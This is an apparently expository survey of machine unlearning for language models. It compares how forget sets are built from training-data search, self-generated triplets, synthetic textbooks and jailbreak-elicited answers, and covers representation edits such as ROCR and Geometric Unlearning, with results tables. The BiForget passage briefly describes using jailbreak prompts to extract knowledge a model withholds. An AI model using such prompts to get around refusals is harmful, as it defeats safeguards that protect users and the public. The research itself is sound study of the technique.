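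CleanSlate measures whether a model can continue a text exactly. Jha and colleagues slide a window over each work, give the model 100 characters and calculate the probability that it will produce the next 100 exactly. They count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. Each unlearning request names 50 works, and successful unlearning makes their passages unextractable without affecting passages from other works.

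One study compared several ways of building the forget set. Two used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, to search different training collections. A third searched for exact string matches. As a stress test, the study also included an "evaluation-aware" set built from all the passages that the benchmark would later test, which no real developer could do.

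With SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, the searches removed an average of only 20.5% to 21.6% of the extractable passages from the requested works across six models, and slightly more from works that nobody had asked to remove. The evaluation-aware set removed 99.4% from the requested works and 86.3% from the others, but it also lowered scores on six general tests by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

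It would be wrong to conclude that lexical search is simply too weak, because other unlearning methods did much more with the same forget sets. Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the models with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains the model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions:

| Forget set | Method | Requested passages removed | Other passages removed | Change on general tests (points) |
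|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25 search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| BM25 search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

No combination removed only the requested songs and books. When those disappeared, most of the others did too, even when the forget set contained the exact test passages. Jha and colleagues think this happens because works share phrases and sources in the training data. It's also possible that these methods weaken a model's ability to recite in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones meant more training steps, so the comparison between searches reflects quantity as well as content.

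Jha and colleagues wanted the models to stop reciting a work but still know what happens in it, so they also asked factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. After unlearning with UNDIAL and the evaluation-aware set, none of the requested passages could be extracted, and accuracy on these questions fell by only 2.6 points on average. That suits a songwriter who objects to copying, but the novelist wants the model to forget the facts, and a forget set made only of passages to recite may leave them in place.

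## Generating more examples from a name or a few seeds

A developer who can't search the training data can have a language model write texts about the target instead, so the novelist needs to supply only his name. Developers often use the same model they want to unlearn the target, because its outputs indicate what it has learned.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) describes a method of this kind that uses no retain set or outside text. The paper first defines what the model should forget.

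### A concept as a set of triplets

A knowledge triplet states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, study at, Hogwarts). Yamashita and colleagues define a concept as the set $U$ of all triplets in the model's knowledge that have the target as their subject or object. Let $M(x)$ be the model's reply to a prompt $x$, and let $g$ be a function that extracts the triplets from a text. The model has unlearned the concept if, for every prompt $x$ and every triplet $t$ in $U$,

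$$t \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; t \notin g(x + M(x))$$

where $x + M(x)$ is the prompt followed by the reply. The model may repeat a fact that the user has already stated, but it may not add one. If a user asks who defeated Voldemort and the model replies "Harry Potter", the question and the reply together contain the triplet (Harry Potter, defeat, Voldemort), so the model fails.

Yamashita and colleagues test two cases, since nobody can check every possible prompt. In node unlearning, the model must not name the target when the prompt gives a relation and an attribute, as in the question about Voldemort. In edge unlearning, the model must not give the attribute when the prompt names the target, as in "Where did Harry Potter study?" The terms come from knowledge graphs, where people and things are nodes and the relations between them are edges.

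### One round with Harry Potter

Before the first round, the program prompts the original model for information about Harry Potter and stores the answer, which might be a sentence about a fictional wizard who studied at Hogwarts. The stored answer stays the same throughout training.

At the start of each round, the program shows the current model a few worked examples and asks for its knowledge of Harry Potter in triplet format. Whenever the model finishes a line, the program starts the next one with an opening bracket and "Harry Potter", so the model has to keep adding statements about him. For example, it might write that he defeated Voldemort, studied at Hogwarts and is Ron Weasley's brother.

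Some triplets will be false, because the format forces the model to keep generating them even when it has no more facts to draw on. A frozen copy of the original model therefore labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false, and should reject the claim about Ron. The same copy rewrites each remaining triplet as ten different sentences, and the program splits every sentence after the target's name. For example, "Harry Potter defeated Voldemort" becomes $X_{\text{ent}}$ = "Harry Potter" and $X_{\text{attr}}$ = "defeated Voldemort".

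Two updates follow, one for each of these losses:

$$L_1 = \log \pi_\theta(X_{\text{attr}} \mid X_{\text{ent}}) \qquad L_2 = \log \pi_\theta(X_{\text{sent}})$$

The first update makes the attribute less likely after the name. The second makes the stored sentences, $X_{\text{sent}}$, less likely as a whole. Both losses are forms of GA, and NPO can replace GA in either one.

In the next round, the partly unlearned model lists its triplets again. If it no longer produces Voldemort, it must complete the line with something else, perhaps the name of Harry's godfather, and the method then suppresses that. In a run on Jesus Christ, the early triplets included his birthplace and his disciples, while a late one gave the number of languages the Bible has been translated into. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that a shift to such marginal facts could signal when to stop.

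### The test on 30 real people

Yamashita and colleagues built a dataset, WIKI-FACT, that gives each person's full Wikipedia article and a list of attributes from the Wikidata database. They unlearned 30 people one at a time. To measure node accuracy, they masked the person's name in the article and asked the model to fill it in. To measure edge accuracy, they asked it to complete sentences with an attribute missing. They counted only the items that the original model got right, so it scores 100% on both by definition. The same tests on 20 other people measured the damage. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with general ability averaged over seven standard tests:

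| Method | Target's name | Target's attributes | Others' names | Others' attributes | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.2 |
| GA on the Wikipedia article | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| NPO on the Wikipedia article | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 | 57.1 |
| Triplet loss only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 61.3 |
| Sentence loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 | 51.0 |
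| Both losses | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Both losses, with a list of relations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 | 60.6 |

The zero accuracies are less informative than they seem, because Yamashita and colleagues checked the model every five epochs, up to 50, for each target and reported the earliest point at which both accuracies were zero. A method that keeps training until accuracy reaches zero will usually get there, and plain GA did too. The amount of other knowledge left at that point is more informative. With both losses, 84.0% of other people's attributes remained, compared with 12.4% with plain GA.

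To stop this precisely, a developer would need to test against a list of true facts about the target, and the novelist has provided only three.

The two losses complement each other. With the triplet loss alone, the model could still fill in the target's name 80.1% of the time. This is probably because the training sentences put the name before the attribute, as do all the examples that guide the rewriting. Training on such sentences does little to make the model forget who defeated Voldemort. The sentence loss alone removed the name, but it took longer to remove the attributes, and the extra updates damaged knowledge of other people. Adding the triplet loss allowed training to stop earlier.

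The advantage was less consistent on TOFU. After learning about 20 invented authors, Mistral-7B kept 69.4% of the other authors' attributes with both losses and 67.9% with plain GA. The difference was much larger for their names, at 72.2% against 38.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in attributes was also large, at 61.1% against 4.1%.

### Forgetting facts that the model never listed

The generated triplets covered only 38.0% of the test facts that Mistral-7B knew about the unlearning targets. After unlearning, the model could not answer questions about any of the other 62.0% either.

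General damage can't account for all of this, since the model kept 84.0% of other people's attributes. The stored sentences probably mentioned some of the missing facts. With the triplet loss alone, the model still kept 23.9% of the target's attributes. The rest of the forgetting may be transfer from listed facts to unlisted ones, but the experiment doesn't measure how much came from each source.

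To increase coverage, Yamashita and colleagues gave the model a list of relations to complete, such as place of birth and occupation. Coverage rose to 88.0%. The target accuracies were already zero, but accuracy on other people's attributes rose from 84.0% to 89.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, coverage rose from 42.6% to 87.1%, and accuracy on other people's attributes rose from 70.3% to 85.7%. More complete lists thus made the forgetting more selective. But the relations came from the same collection that determined which attributes were tested, so a developer who has to guess the relevant relations should expect a smaller gain.

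A later experiment found almost no transfer between facts about the same person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors, then ran GA on five of the ten. This resembles the novelist's request, except that he lists a smaller share. They used a first-order approximation to predict how one training step on the forget set $F$ changes the loss on another set $D$:

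$$\Delta L_F(D) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients on the two sets. If the gradients point in similar directions, forgetting one set also harms performance on the other. To separate transfer from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtracted the loss increase on other authors from the increase on the five omitted pairs. The difference stayed near zero throughout training.

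The probabilities of the correct answers show the same pattern. After 60 steps, the probability had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the five listed pairs, from 0.996 to 0.624 for the omitted ones, and from 0.995 to 0.658 for other authors. The model forgot the omitted facts about as much as it forgot facts about other authors.

Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kim and colleagues trained on five fixed questions per author, while Yamashita and colleagues used general descriptions of the person, ten wordings of each triplet and new triplets at every round. Facts about a celebrity also occur together in many training texts, whereas the TOFU facts came from separate question-answer pairs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The TOFU result is probably the better guide for a private individual like the novelist, so the developer shouldn't expect unlearning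 three questions to make the model forget the answers to the other seventeen.

Adding guesses to the request can also make the model worse at answering other questions. When Kim and colleagues added five extra pairs per author that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about other authors after 60 steps was 0.412, compared with 0.658 without them. The extra training had nothing to erase, and its gradients overlapped broadly with those for knowledge the model should keep.

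Their own method, CONFS, therefore prompts the model to state information about a person as triplets, asks follow-up questions to draw out missing details, and keeps a statement only if the model repeats it consistently across several samples. False statements that pass this test stay in the forget set, since they would otherwise remain in the model's answers.

The definition by triplets is also limited to facts one step away from the target, and Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject needs a different kind of forget set.

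### Three other pipelines

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates a textbook from the name of a subject. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) questions the target model directly and also uses deceptive prompts to try to extract more. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, a method that produces a list of forbidden names and phrases instead of texts.

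| | Textbook synthesis | BiForget | PURGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Name of a subject | Name of a subject, or specific statements | Name of a person and existing questions about them |
| Generator | GPT-4o-mini | The target model | The target model answers; GPT-4 extracts the names and phrases |
| Filter | Keeps the 20,000 longest sentences | Checks the subject; screens some answers for signs of memorisation | People check the list and keep the top 50 entries |
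| Example of the gain | Biosecurity accuracy fell from 67.5% to 30.9%; with a plain list of facts, to 45.7% (RMU, Mistral-7B) | Biosecurity accuracy fell from 71.1% to 26.5%; with textbook text, to 33.0% (RMU, Llama-3-8B) | Overlap with correct answers fell from 0.52 to 0.42; with refusal training on the same questions, to 0.48 (Phi-3-Mini) |

In textbook synthesis, GPT-4o-mini first names ten branches of the subject. For each branch, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, for 800 in total. It then writes five chapters on each bullet point. The program splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the longest 20,000.

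Filtering by length is crude. For example, one of the sample passages from the biosecurity textbook is about tea drinking in Asian cultures, apparently from a chapter for young readers.

Zhu and colleagues tested the sets on two models with RMU and two other unlearning methods. Their trade-off score is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the target subject, minus half the average percentage fall on three general tests. The table gives averages over the six combinations:

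| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-chosen texts, or excerpts from the novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Textbook without the planning steps | 14.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| Articles filtered from large collections | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Plain list of facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

The textbook beat both of the other automatic sets on average. But in biosecurity, the expert-chosen texts did better in five of the six combinations, and in cybersecurity, they had the lower average only because one combination badly damaged the model. On Harry Potter, the textbook beat the novels, possibly because the test covers facts, which appear more directly in a textbook than in a story. The Harry Potter results are less reliable than the others because two of the published textbook rows have the same accuracies as the novel excerpts but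 higher scores.

**BiForget.** Xu and colleagues have the target model generate the examples, using prompt templates that GPT-5 wrote. In the first stage, the model lists points about the subject, such as characters in Harry Potter, and answers questions about each one at several levels of randomness. A check discards off-topic answers. The program measures the variety of the texts by the average distance between their embeddings, and stops when new texts change this average by less than 0.001.

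The second stage looks for knowledge that ordinary questions may not bring out. It collects 1,000 answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One jailbreak has the model continue a scene in which a villain explains his plans. The stage also has the model write 1,000 question-answer pairs and keeps those with probabilities high enough to suggest memorisation.

For Harry Potter, this produced 4,122 chunks of 128 tokens, compared with 8,401 from the novels and 20,806 from the textbook pipeline. Xu and colleagues also report that the BiForget texts are the most relevant of the three, as measured by closeness to the embedding of the subject's name. Since even the novels are less relevant to Harry Potter by this measure, texts seem to score higher when they keep mentioning the name.

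The unlearning results are better evidence. With RMU on Llama-3-8B, BiForget left 62.7% accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 45.0% for the textbook set and 63.8% for the original model. But the size of that gap depends on the training settings. Zhu and colleagues used the same model, method and textbook data and got much weaker forgetting (49.2% biosecurity accuracy) and much less damage (59.7% on general knowledge). On the Harry Potter task, all the methods severely damaged knowledge that the model should have kept. The best score on that knowledge was 20.8, compared with 74.5 for a retrained model.

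It is unclear how much the adversarial stage contributes. Removing it made a membership inference attack more successful, moving the leakage score from −15.08 to −24.46, where zero is ideal. But Xu and colleagues ran this comparison with GA. Even with the full BiForget set, GA had reduced the model's retained knowledge to zero, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra 2,000 attempts help a model that still works.

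In **PURGE**, Zaradoukas and colleagues start with questions from the RWKU benchmark about famous people. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 extracts from the answers a list of the names, titles, places and phrases that best characterise each person. For Stephen King, the list might contain *Carrie* and his pen name, Richard Bachman.

Training then uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely. An answer scores 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its score $r$ relative to the group:

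$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the model answers a question about King's first novel four times and mentions *Carrie* in three of the answers, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer that omits *Carrie* gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four answers mention *Carrie*, every advantage is zero, so the scores provide no training signal. Another term keeps the model close to its earlier version.

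The list is much shorter than other forget sets, at about 1/22 of the 298,067 tokens per person used for NPO. This count excludes the answers the model writes during training. PURGE produced only modest forgetting. On direct questions, it lowered the overlap with correct answers to 0.42, while NPO lowered it to 0.26. PURGE did less damage to neighbouring knowledge, lowering that score from 0.54 to 0.53, while NPO lowered it to 0.46.

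Rewarding the absence of exact phrases also permits near misses. When asked for the singer Marie Osmond's first single, "Paper Roses", the unlearned model answered "Paper Rosie". This satisfies the reward, but a reader could work out the title from it. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't capture paraphrases and that the model may still hold the knowledge internally.

### Variety compared with quantity

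The coreset effect suggests that more text on the same subject adds little. It also weakens the case that BiForget's dataset can be small because its texts are better, since a random sample of the expert-chosen articles might have worked as well.

The textbook experiment separates variety from quantity more clearly. Zhu and colleagues removed the bullet points, the audiences and the branches in turn, and generated 5,000 chapters instead of 4,000 so that the simpler versions did not have less material. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, the overlap of word sequences between texts, so a higher value means less variety. In biosecurity, removing all three steps raised Self-BLEU from 0.76 to 0.93 and lowered the trade-off score from 17.8 to 14.2. In cybersecurity, repetition rose almost as much, but the trade-off score barely changed.

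Even in biosecurity, the benefit depended on the unlearning method. With RMU, the repetitive textbook did better than the full one on both models (26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama). Most of the average gain came from representation rerouting, which pushes activations on forget texts away from their original directions. With this method, Llama scored 21.4 with the full textbook and 5.0 with the repetitive one. RMU may need less variety because it can work from little more than a subject's vocabulary, as the earlier keyword experiment suggested.

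For individual facts, variety can mean new wordings. Xu and colleagues had the target model rephrase every TOFU pair about the authors to be forgotten, then added the new versions to the originals. A method passes TOFU's statistical test if it scores above 0.05. With the added versions, NPO's score rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for 10 forgotten authors and from 0.27 to 0.33 for two. OBLIVIATE, which combines masking with distillation, rose from 0.08 to 0.92 for two authors. Model usefulness hardly changed. Rephrasing also made the forget sets larger, so variety may not explain all of the gains. Yamashita and colleagues didn't test their method with fewer than ten sentences per triplet, so the value of its varied wordings is also unknown.

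Rewording a question still leaves out other kinds of questions about the same fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a forget set that includes them. Gemini-3-Pro extracted 25 facts about each topic, and ChatGPT and human reviewers checked them. Each fact became a direct question, a reverse question that gives the answer and asks for the topic, and an indirect question that never names the topic. For the Challenger disaster, the three questions ask how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and how many seconds into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Geometric unlearning, which works on internal representations, also uses prompts built around an anchor example.

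### What self-generated examples miss

The argument for letting the target model write its own forget set is that its texts should match its knowledge. Xu and colleagues formalize this. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then generated texts that are closer to the original training texts will produce a training step closer to the ideal one. But they assume that the target model's texts are closer than another model's, which is the point in dispute.

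Experiments give mixed results on whether a model forgets more when trained on text it wrote itself. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a model's own text produced stronger forgetting than samples from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large general collection, but this was a weak comparison because those samples were not about a particular target. Zhu and colleagues compared textbooks on the same subject written by Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o-mini. In the biosecurity tests with representation rerouting, Mistral scored 29.0 on its own textbook and 21.5 on GPT-4o-mini's. Llama scored only 12.7 on its own, compared with 18.1 on Mistral's and 21.4 on GPT-4o-mini's. Llama's textbook gave the worst results for both models, so the quality of the writing can matter more than whether the model wrote it. On Harry Potter, all three textbooks worked about equally well.

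A model can also write questions that are easy for it to verify but of little use for forgetting. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) tested DirectQA, a method that asks the target model to write questions and answers about a person and keeps the pairs that the model confirms. After GA on these pairs, Llama-2-7B's score on what it should have forgotten fell from 0.678 to 0.675. GA on a set that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia passages lowered that score to 0.596, but also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.690 to 0.638.

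The format of the request causes some omissions. Yamashita and colleagues include triplets in which the target is the object in their definition of the concept, but their program starts every line with the target's name, so it never extracts them. It would extract facts about the novelist, but not facts about his mother that mention him.

A model that knows little about a subject may generate examples that don't represent it well. Llama-3-8B answered only 47.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, and BiForget's examples did worse on that subject than expert-chosen texts with all three unlearning methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to the model's weak knowledge.

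A private individual presents the same difficulty. Even for people with Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 accepted 68.6% of Mistral's triplets and 54.9% of Llama's among those that had passed the original model's own check. Replacing the self-check with GPT-4o raised both figures to about 96%. Llama then kept 83.1% of other people's attributes, up from 70.3%, but Mistral's figure fell from 84.0% to 78.9%. For an obscure novelist, GPT-4o may be unable to tell a true fact from an invented one. The developer could ask the novelist to check the list, but the novelist can confirm only whether a statement is true, not whether the model learned it or guessed.

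## Using a few examples to change the model's internal representations

A developer can use a few examples to find where the model represents the novelist and then change that representation, instead of suppressing a list of texts. If the model uses that representation to answer every question about him, an edit based on five sentences might also change its answers to questions worded in ways that nobody used in training.

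How models recall facts gives some reason to expect this. A language model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's state separately. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) builds on research which found that early layers gather information about a person at the last token of the name. The MLPs then add attributes there, such as a profession, and later layers use these attributes to answer.

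Lowering the probability of "1947" after "When was Stephen King born?" may do little to its probability after "Stephen King was born in the year ___". But both prompts produce a similar internal state at the token "King". If that state no longer identifies him, the model should fail on both prompts, and also on a multiple-choice version where the answer is just a letter.

The two states are not identical, because attention has mixed in the words before the name. Words after the name don't affect the state at that token, since these models process text from left to right, so all sentences that open with "Stephen King" produce the same state there. The argument doesn't cover questions that leave the name out, such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?", because the model doesn't pass through that state before it starts to answer.

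### Redirecting one person to another

Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), Ye and colleagues' method, makes a model treat a target concept as if it were a replacement concept. In their main example, the model treats Stephen King as if he were Donald Trump. ROCR uses a formula, not training, to compute a change to one matrix in one MLP layer.

An MLP converts the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, called the key $k$, that indicates which patterns the layer has detected. It then multiplies the key by a matrix $W$ and adds the result, $v = Wk$, to the hidden state. ROCR changes $W$ so that King's key produces a different output.

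To find King's key, ROCR runs five sentences that contain his name through the model, each formatted as a chat message. It records the key at the last token of the name and averages the five to get $k_f$. It also averages the layer's hidden states to get $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump. The desired change in the layer's output is $R = h_t - h_f$.

The edit should leave other subjects alone. ROCR therefore collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and finds the directions that none of them uses, known as a null space. A matrix $P$ keeps the part of a key that lies in those directions and sets the rest to zero. The change to $W$ is then

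$$\Delta = R\,k_f^\top P\,\left(k_f k_f^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by any key $k$ and simplifying gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{k_f^\top P\,k}{1 + k_f^\top P\,k_f}\; R$$

So the edit can move the layer's output only along $R$, the line from King to Trump, and the fraction determines how far.

Suppose, as an invented example of the effect on new wordings, that each key has only two numbers, King's average key is (3, 4), and all the Wikipedia keys lie along (1, 0). The unused direction is then (0, 1), so $P = \text{diag}(0, 1)$ and only the second number of each key counts. The denominator is $1 + 4 \times 4 = 17$.

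| Key | What produces it | Share of the redirection |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Average of the five sentences about King | 16/17 |
| (1, 0) | Protected Wikipedia text | 0 |
| (3, 2) | A reworded question about King | 8/17 |
| (0, 4) | A stranger who is missing from the Wikipedia sample | 16/17 |

The edit redirects King's own key almost fully, falling slightly short because the formula also penalises large updates. The reworded question gets less than half of the redirection, although (3, 2) and (3, 4) point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.94). Much of what they share lies in the protected direction, where the edit has no effect. Protecting other knowledge can therefore reduce transfer to new wordings. The protection is also incomplete, since the model would confuse the stranger with Trump as thoroughly as it confuses King with Trump.

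Adding more sentences doesn't solve this. If the second number ranged from 2 to 6 across the five sentences, with an average of 4, the edit would move one sentence 8/17 of the way and another 24/17 of the way, past the target. More sentences make the average more reliable, but the edit still responds to only one direction, so a pen name whose key has little in common with $k_f$ would need a separate edit.

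Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and 100,000 Wikipedia entries probably use every direction at least slightly. An implementation therefore has to treat weakly used directions as free, and only experiments can show how much overlap a reworded question keeps. On Ye and colleagues' own benchmark, ROCR lowered the probability of correct answers in all four question formats, though unevenly. It took 21 seconds per person, compared with almost 13 minutes for NPO. The 21 seconds exclude the time to compute the Wikipedia keys, which a developer has to do only once per model.

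ROCR worked best when it edited fairly early layers. Ye and colleagues suggest that an early edit disrupts more of the later recall, but that the model has not yet formed a clear representation of the person in the very first layers.

### What the target turns into

Redirection requires the developer to choose a replacement. Ye and colleagues tried three well-known people (Donald Trump, Tim Cook and Haruki Murakami), an obscure one (Augustin Chaho), the game Minecraft and the avocado. Among the people, more famous replacements almost always led to better forgetting. Ye and colleagues think recalling a great deal about the replacement helps override what the model knows about the target. Minecraft also worked well, although redirecting a person to a different kind of thing was slightly less effective overall.

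The redirected models gave fluent but false answers. When Ye and colleagues asked for the title of King's first novel, the model redirected to Trump named *The Art of the Deal*, and the model redirected to Tim Cook replied that "Stephen Cook is not a novelist". Asked a different question, the model redirected to Minecraft called King a physicist. These answers don't reveal the forgotten facts, but a novelist who asked a company to forget him may not want its model to make false claims about him, such as that he was the 45th president of the United States.

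Two variants avoid naming another person. One replaces $h_t$ with random noise and produces slightly less forgetting. The other uses a vector that Ye and colleagues optimised to make the model refuse. This second variant beat the standard version on some tasks, but its effect varied more between question formats and was strongest on direct questions. A refusal suits the novelist better than a false biography, so he may have to accept forgetting that carries over less well to reworded questions.

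In *AutoAnchor*, Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026) showed that replacing a concept with one of similar meaning can make it harder to remove from an image generator. To remove Van Gogh's style, they had a language model suggest alternatives and averaged them. When this average took the place of the hand-picked replacements in three existing methods, the images matched the Van Gogh prompts more closely than before (for one method, the score rose from 30.85 to 31.29, where lower is better). They then adjusted the replacement until it influenced the same regions of an image as the target did, and all three methods removed the style better than they originally had (the same score fell to 25.02). In *SPACE*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, in cases where no pictures of the target remain. They trained the model on pictures of related things instead,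 while pushing its internal features away from the target's name. In a test on fruits, accuracy at identifying the target fell from 74.2% to 5.4%, but only to 37.6% when they didn't rank the pictures by similarity to the target. SPACE is designed to preserve the model's answers to written questions about the target, so here forgetting should not carry over from pictures to text.

### Geometric Unlearning

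Geometric Unlearning (GU) moves the hidden states around the target's name towards a state in which the model expresses uncertainty, so it needs no replacement person. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Less is More* for developers who have a name but no training texts. They cite evidence that the hidden states at the end of a prompt already contain information about the answer, such as its length or which option the model will pick in a multiple-choice question. Changing this internal plan could therefore make the forgetting carry over to many wordings of a question. However, GU changes the states around the name, which may not be where the plan is clearest.

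GU starts with a small set of safe reference prompts that reliably make the model refuse or express uncertainty. For each layer it will edit, GU averages the prompts' hidden states to get $\mu$. It then runs a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and keeps the top four. These span the safe subspace. If they are the columns of a matrix $V$, then $S = VV^\top$ projects any state onto that subspace.

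Next, GPT-5 writes prompts that contain the target's name and cover eight kinds of request, including biographies, factual questions, comparisons, dialogues and summaries. Everything else in the prompts is fictional, and each answer is a placeholder such as "Not sure," so the developer never has to handle a true fact about the person. For example, one prompt asks for a two-sentence biography of the TOFU author Nikolai Abilov in a fictional setting.

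For each occurrence of the name, GU averages the hidden states in a short window of tokens around it to get $z$. The difference from the safe average is $d = z - \mu$, which has a part inside the safe subspace, $d_{\text{in}} = Sd$, and a part outside it, $d_{\text{out}} = d - Sd$. Training lowers two losses, averaged over the prompts and layers:

$$L_{\text{cent}} = \lVert d \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{fold}} = 1 - \cos\left(d,\; d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}}\right) = 2\,\frac{\lVert d_{\text{out}} \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

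The centre loss pulls the state towards the safe average. The fold loss measures what share of $d$, the difference between the two, lies outside the safe subspace, by comparing $d$ with its mirror image across that subspace. Suppose the safe subspace is the horizontal axis and $d$ is (1, 2). The centre loss is 5 and the fold loss is 1.6. Halving $d$ to (0.5, 1) cuts the centre loss to 1.25 but leaves the fold loss at 1.6, because the direction hasn't changed. Moving $d$ to (1, 0) brings the fold loss to zero.

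A distillation term protects everything else by keeping the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, the teacher. It applies to the tokens outside the window and to a separate set of prompts about other invented names. Half of these names resemble the target's, for example by sharing a first name or surname, so that forgetting one Nikolai doesn't affect the others.

Tan and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time while unlearning 10 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. The full method reduced the overlap with correct answers (ROUGE) to 0.051, compared with 0.277 without the centre loss and 0.391 without the fold loss. Removing the distillation terms made forgetting slightly stronger but reduced the model's usefulness from 0.591 to 0.201.

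About ten reference prompts were enough. On a smaller model, usefulness was 0.508 with ten prompts and 0.335 with two. Tan and colleagues also report that 16 directions capture 98% of the variation between the reference states, and take this as evidence that safe behaviour has a simple structure. If they used 20 reference prompts, the largest number in their tests, this evidence is weak, because 20 states can vary along at most 19 directions.

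With 20 authors to forget, GU lowered the overlap with correct answers to 0.060 on Llama-3.2-1B, while usefulness fell only from 0.598 to 0.577. The competing methods trained on the real question-answer pairs, and all left an overlap of about 0.25 or more except GA, which destroyed the model's usefulness. Having the original texts can still be an advantage, however, since on Llama-2-7B, GradDiff trained on the real pairs did better than GU on both overlap (0.005 against 0.058) and usefulness (0.617 against 0.598).

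GU did worse than the other methods on extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. On the smaller model, the score was 0.172 after GU and at most 0.099 after the other methods. After GU, the model declines questions about Abilov, but someone who already knows the start of an answer can get more of the rest than they could after the other methods.

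This fits with GU working best in the last layers. Editing the first layer or a middle layer left extraction strength at almost 0.5, while editing the last two layers reduced it to 0.172. ROCR works best in early layers, probably because it has to replace the person before the model retrieves his attributes. GU may leave that retrieval largely intact and change how the last layers turn the result into an answer.

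Tan and colleagues also trained the other methods on GU's synthetic prompts. NPO left an overlap of 0.751 and RMU 0.797, so the prompts alone don't explain GU's success. But the comparison is unfair to NPO and GA if they used the placeholder answers, because they would then have trained the model not to say "Not sure." It is fairer to RMU, which needs no answers.

Ten synthetic prompts per name were too few, and 40 began to damage other knowledge, so Tan and colleagues recommend 20 to 30.

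### Aliases, misspellings and paraphrases

The form of the name in the synthetic prompts made a large difference. Tan and colleagues built them with the full name, a misspelling or an alias, and then tested the model on the usual TOFU questions. They also took the model that had unlearned the full name and asked it paraphrased questions and questions with an alias:

| Name in the unlearning prompts | Questions afterwards | Overlap with correct answers | Extraction strength |
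|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Original | 0.060 | 0.172 |
| Full name | Paraphrased | 0.095 | 0.127 |
| Full name | With an alias | 0.113 | 0.192 |
| Misspelled name | Original | 0.352 | 0.315 |
| Alias | Original | 0.415 | 0.389 |

Forgetting carried over from the full name to the alias, but poorly in the other direction. General damage can't explain the gap, since usefulness was between 0.571 and 0.577 whichever name the prompts contained. The model learned its facts about each author from questions that use the full name, so prompts with an alias may evoke states with little connection to those facts. The distillation prompts could add to the problem, because they train the model to leave similar names unchanged, and a misspelling is similar to the correct name.

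The result for paraphrases is good evidence that the forgetting GU produces carries over to reworded questions, at least when they keep the name. The result for aliases is harder to interpret, because Tan and colleagues give no scores for the original model on those questions. If the original model had never connected the alias with the author, it would have scored low before unlearning too.

A novelist should therefore give his name exactly as it appears in the texts about him, and list any pen names separately. Tan and colleagues expect GU to be weaker when people refer to the target indirectly or in another language. They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on a fifth of the forgotten data. The overlap with correct answers rose after both methods, though about half as much after GU as after NPO, so GU had not erased everything.

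### Using distinctions the model already makes

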